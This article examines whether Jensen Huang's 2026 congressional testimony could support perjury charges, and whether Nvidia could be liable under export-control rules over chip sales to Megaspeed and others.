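"I made statements that were truthful" is even harder to prosecute, because it literally means only that some of Huang's statements were true. A prosecutor could argue that in context it plainly meant yes, and courts do let juries consider context, but Warren had asked for a yes or a no and Huang gave neither.

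Huang took a bigger risk when he said "It was not a lie", because he was swearing to what he had believed in May 2025. If he knew then that smugglers were getting Nvidia's chips into China, the denial would be perjury, even though he made the original remark to a reporter. Prosecutors would need the same evidence that investors lack, such as a warning that reached him before the Taipei interview.

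Huang gave a similar denial about his Bloomberg interview in the autumn of 2026, according to Inquisitr's *Warren to begin seeking criminal referral of Jensen Huang for alleged perjury* (2026). In Warren's summary, he told Bloomberg there was no evidence of smuggling. If he said that about Nvidia's chips in general, he would have a serious problem, because he has testified that he knew of evidence of diversion by early 2026. But the published quotations from the interview are about Megaspeed, which he still says he believes diverted nothing.

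### "Not that I recall"

A witness who swears that he can't remember something he does remember can be prosecuted for lying. Prosecutors have to prove indirectly that he remembered, perhaps with a message he sent about the subject the day before he testified. They would have to do this separately for each answer, so they couldn't build a case just from the 138 times Huang said "I do not recall" in the House.

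Gallego asked Huang whether anyone had ever told him that Alice Huang might be working with Chinese intelligence, and said senators would "fully try to prosecute" if they later found information to the contrary. "Not that I recall," Huang said. To prove that answer false, a prosecutor would first have to find someone who had told him. One possible source is the FBI, which gave Nvidia's leaders at least two "defensive briefings" on Chinese espionage tactics, according to Reuters' *US Justice Dept did not open probe into Huang before reinstatement* (2026). It isn't clear whether Jensen Huang attended, or whether the briefings were about Alice Huang in particular.

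Jensen Huang's sworn statement that he didn't believe she was an intelligence asset would be even harder to challenge. Attorney General Todd Blanche said on 6 December, "I don't even know that she is a spy," according to CBS News' *Transcript* (2026) of the interview. Even if the government later proved that she was, it would also have to prove that Huang had believed it.

The clearest conflict for a prosecutor to investigate is over when Huang learned of Nvidia's decision to stop selling to Megaspeed. He told the House that he learned of it "quite a bit later", but Teter swore that he told Huang "right away". Huang's answer was definite and the subject was important. He was less definite by the time he reached the Senate, and Kuo quotes him as saying "I don't recall when I learned". Teter's word alone wouldn't be enough for a perjury conviction, but a calendar entry or an email about the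 conversation might corroborate it. A jury would still have to rule out an honest lapse of memory.

Huang gave the Senate a reason for the block that he couldn't give the House two days earlier, but Kuo reports that Huang said he had learned it only that week. If so, both answers were honest. A separate statute lets prosecutors convict a witness of making two irreconcilable statements under oath without proving which was false, but it covers only court and grand jury proceedings.

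Silence usually isn't a crime either. The federal appeals court in Washington held in 2008 that concealment under section 1001 requires a legal duty to disclose, and a witness generally has no duty to volunteer information. This helps Jensen Huang, who reportedly didn't tell the House about Alice Huang's request for a job at Nvidia.

Security-clearance forms, by contrast, include questions about such relationships. Elie Honig, a former federal prosecutor, said on CNN that "the key question is timing", as quoted in Raw Story's *Legal expert spots 'big problem' for Jensen Huang* (2026). Honig thought Huang would have "a big problem" if he had renewed his clearance after the relationship began and left her off the form. By Huang's account the affair ran from 2024 until early 2026, so investigators would look for forms he submitted in those years or reports he should have made. Honig also asked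 when Huang's lawyers had advised him that he needn't disclose the affair, and whether that advice was reasonable. By Huang's account, they advised him after the *Times* article.

### Warren's plan for a referral

After the hearing, Warren told the broadcaster MS NOW that Huang had "demonstrably lied to Congress". "That is a felony," she said. She promised to "start the process" of seeking a criminal referral with the other committee members. Inquisitr reports that she called a referral "a pretty serious step" and thought the whole committee should weigh in.

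Faisal notes that it isn't clear which statements she considers perjury. Her questions focused on how Huang's public remarks differed from what newspapers had already reported, which is mostly evidence about unsworn statements. For a referral, she would need to identify specific sworn answers and show that he didn't believe them. She hasn't yet done so, and her use of "demonstrably" isn't justified until she does.

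A criminal referral is usually a letter to the Justice Department that sets out the testimony and the evidence that contradicts it. A single member of Congress can send one, but it carries more weight if a committee approves it or members of both parties sign it. The department can open an investigation without a referral and does not have to act on one.

A congressional referral can lead to a criminal trial, as it did for the baseball pitcher Roger Clemens. In 2008 the chairman and the senior Republican of a House committee asked the Justice Department to investigate his sworn denial that he had used steroids or human growth hormone. Prosecutors charged him in 2010, and a jury acquitted him on all counts in 2012.

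Republicans control the Banking Committee until January, and several have reasons to refuse Warren a referral. Ricketts said he didn't believe a word from Huang, but saying so is easier than identifying a false answer and asking prosecutors to act on it. A referral would also embarrass Trump, who says the department has already cleared Huang. A careful senator of either party might want to see Nvidia's documents and hear from Lutnick first.

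Democrats take control of the Senate in January 2027, and Warren is expected to chair the committee. She would then decide what it investigates and when it meets. If the Democrats voted together, they could approve a referral and issue subpoenas without Republican votes. The subpoenas could matter more than the referral, because the committee needs records from 2025 to find out what Huang knew. Scott has already demanded that Nvidia keep its records, "no matter how tangential", according to Hendrix's transcript. Anyone who destroyed them to keep them from the committee would risk a charge of obstruction.

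Warren also wants Nvidia's export licence applications. She asked Huang whether the company had told the Commerce Department that China's military had no reason to rely on diverted chips. He said Nvidia had told the department that China's armed forces probably wouldn't rely on US technology. According to Faisal, she then reminded him that the committee could vote to make the applications public, and he said he didn't understand the question. Export law normally keeps the applications confidential, but the full committee can release them if it decides that secrecy is against the national interest.

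A knowingly false statement in a licence application is a crime even if it isn't made under oath. The sentence Huang described is a forecast, so prosecutors would have to show that Nvidia didn't believe it, or that it supported the forecast with claims it knew were false.

The Justice Department will still answer to Trump after January, and he could also pardon Huang. If he doesn't, prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges over the December testimony, a period that extends almost three years into the next presidential term.

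### What the Justice Department says

Blanche said on 6 December that the department had "absolutely" no evidence that Huang or Nvidia had committed a crime, according to ABC News' *Blanche* (2026). An unnamed department official had said much the same on the day of the Senate hearing.

The value of this assurance depends on how thoroughly Huang was investigated. When the board reinstated him, Trump said that the department had done "a pretty good investigation" and felt that Huang "was exonerated". But Reuters, citing three unnamed people, reports that there was no formal investigation of Huang before his reinstatement. Blanche relied instead on the investigations of Super Micro and Megaspeed. Those investigations had found no evidence that Huang knowingly transferred sensitive technology to China or acted as its agent. Steve Cash, a former CIA officer who heads an association of former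 national security officials, called the absence of any reported investigation into the national security allegations "alarming, if unsurprising".

The findings help Huang because investigators studying two suspected smuggling operations had a good chance of noticing if he was knowingly taking part, and Nvidia gave them documents and interviews. But the investigators had no reason to look for perjury, since Huang didn't testify until more than a week after the board reinstated him.

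Blanche has been more careful than Trump. He says that anyone at Nvidia who turns out to have committed a crime "will be charged", whether it is the chief executive or someone lower (Ma, 2026, *Trump claimed Nvidia's Jensen Huang was 'exonerated'*). He told CBS that the investigations were not "into Nvidia". The same day he told ABC that there were "investigations going into his company", because of "who they are and other companies that they deal with" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Blanche says DOJ probes Nvidia ‘because of who they are’, not crimes*). He probably meant that Nvidia is a witness. He blamed brokers, many of whom the department has charged, for lying and falsifying records to get servers into China.

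Blanche also said that Nvidia was complying with the law. Ma explains that he meant it has a compliance programme, but a company can have one and still break the law. On CBS, Margaret Brennan said that Nvidia itself didn't know whether it had broken the law. When Blanche disputed this, she read him a quotation (Bahney, 2026, *CBS’s Brennan Corners AG Blanche*). The lawyers running the board's investigation haven't finished examining whether Nvidia broke the law.

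### When a seller is liable

Huang says that Nvidia complied with export controls and never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them. Nvidia could have violated the controls even if the second claim is true, because the rules don't depend only on what a seller believes.

The government can impose a civil penalty on an exporter who makes a sale without a required licence, even if the exporter honestly thought that none was needed. The rules on advanced chips also cover sales to a foreign buyer whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China. If investigators found that Megaspeed, which Huang remembers as Singaporean-owned, had such a parent, whoever exported restricted chips to it without a licence could be liable. The exporter would often have been a server maker, not Nvidia.

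Nvidia's own liability is therefore more likely to depend on a second rule, which forbids selling a controlled item while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. Nvidia could break this rule through an otherwise lawful sale of chips to a server maker if it knew that the finished servers would go to China illegally.

The regulations define "knowledge" broadly to include "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. Officials can infer that awareness when a person consciously disregards known facts or wilfully avoids learning more. The regulations don't specify how high the probability has to be.

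Suppose a wholesaler's driver reports that a customer in Penang keeps relabelling crates for Shanghai. The wholesaler tells the driver to stop sending reports and continues to sell to the customer. He may be able to say sincerely that he never concluded the customer was a smuggler, because he avoided thinking about it, but he could still have had knowledge under the export rules.

A company can also be liable for what its employees know, even if its chief executive doesn't know it. In July 2025 Cadence Design Systems, an American maker of chip-design software, agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university on the US blacklist. Employees in China knew that the buyer was using another name, and some hid this from the company's export-compliance staff. Cadence was guilty even though those staff could have sworn truthfully that they didn't believe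 they were supplying the university.

Huang's claim about what Nvidia believed has the same weakness, since he has testified that he left export compliance to Teter.

### Megaspeed and the red flags

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security publishes a list of "red flags", signs that a buyer may intend to send goods somewhere forbidden. Sellers can generally rely on what a customer says, with no duty to investigate, unless they see a red flag. They must then resolve it or stop. Warren's June letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee, quotes the guidance on sellers who can't explain a red flag but proceed anyway: "you run the risk of having had 'knowledge'". Deliberately ignoring a red flag can increase the penalty.

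A customer with little or no business background is a standard red flag, and Megaspeed had no revenue when Nvidia took it on in 2023. By Teter's account, Nvidia's review found no red flags. The review could still have been reasonable if Nvidia asked where Megaspeed's money was coming from and got a believable answer.

By 2025 Nvidia had more reason to worry about Megaspeed. It knew that Commerce had checked on Megaspeed in late 2024. Kuo reports that Huang told Rounds he had learned of the federal investigation that year. This fits awkwardly with Huang's guess, in answer to another question, that he first heard in about 2025 that Megaspeed might be diverting chips. He could have known about the investigation without knowing what it concerned, but a seller in that position ought to find out. On 13 May 2025, four days before he spoke in Taipei, BIS issued new guidance on preventing the diversion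 of advanced AI chips, with further red flags for sellers. That month it also asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records.

Megaspeed then refused to let Nvidia's staff open its crates, according to Teter, and Nvidia stopped selling to it. The guidance recommends refusing to sell, and Nvidia's refusal is the best evidence for Huang's claim of compliance. The strength of that evidence depends on how soon Nvidia stopped. If Nvidia kept shipping for months while its own doubts grew, it would need to show what it did to resolve them.

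Warren's letter complained that Nvidia still listed Super Micro as a partner after prosecutors charged the server maker's co-founder with smuggling. The charges are against individuals, so Nvidia could lawfully keep Super Micro as a customer, but it would be difficult to argue that the co-founder's indictment wasn't a red flag. The letter also cited press reports that chips had reached Alibaba through OBON, a company based in Thailand.

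Huang said under oath that it took "our company" (he first said "me") "a couple of years" to realise that a chip company's goal is ultimately to "fully comply with laws" (ABC News, *'This Week' Transcript 12-6-26*, 2026). Taken literally, this suggests that Nvidia had some other goal for a couple of years. He may have meant that the company spent too long arguing about what the rules should be, or that the rules were hard to understand. The remark isn't an admission of a violation, but it is strange given his claim that Nvidia complied throughout.

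No public evidence proves that Nvidia broke the export rules, but Huang's assurance that the company didn't believe its customers were diverting chips doesn't prove that it complied.

### The possible penalties

For a civil violation, the government can fine a company roughly $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. An unlawful sale of $100 million of chips could therefore cost the seller up to $200 million, which Nvidia could easily afford. BIS can also ban a company from exporting. A ban would do Nvidia far more damage, but it is very unlikely because it would also harm the American economy. Nvidia's annual report, quoted in Warren's letter, warns investors that violations could bring "criminal sanctions against us, our officers, or our employees".

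A criminal violation of export-control law carries a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors would have to prove that the person acted wilfully, which generally means knowing that the conduct was unlawful. A criminal violation is therefore much harder to prove than a civil one, and nobody has charged Huang with anything.

Kuo argues that Huang either knew about the warning signs and told the public the opposite, or vouched for his supply chain for a year without asking his own lawyers about it. Kuo thinks either could meet the criminal standard. It is doubtful that the second could. In a 2011 patent case, the Supreme Court described wilful blindness as believing that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoiding confirmation of it, and criminal courts use much the same test. A chief executive who never asks his lawyers about a customer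 may only be careless, unless he didn't ask because he was afraid of the answer.
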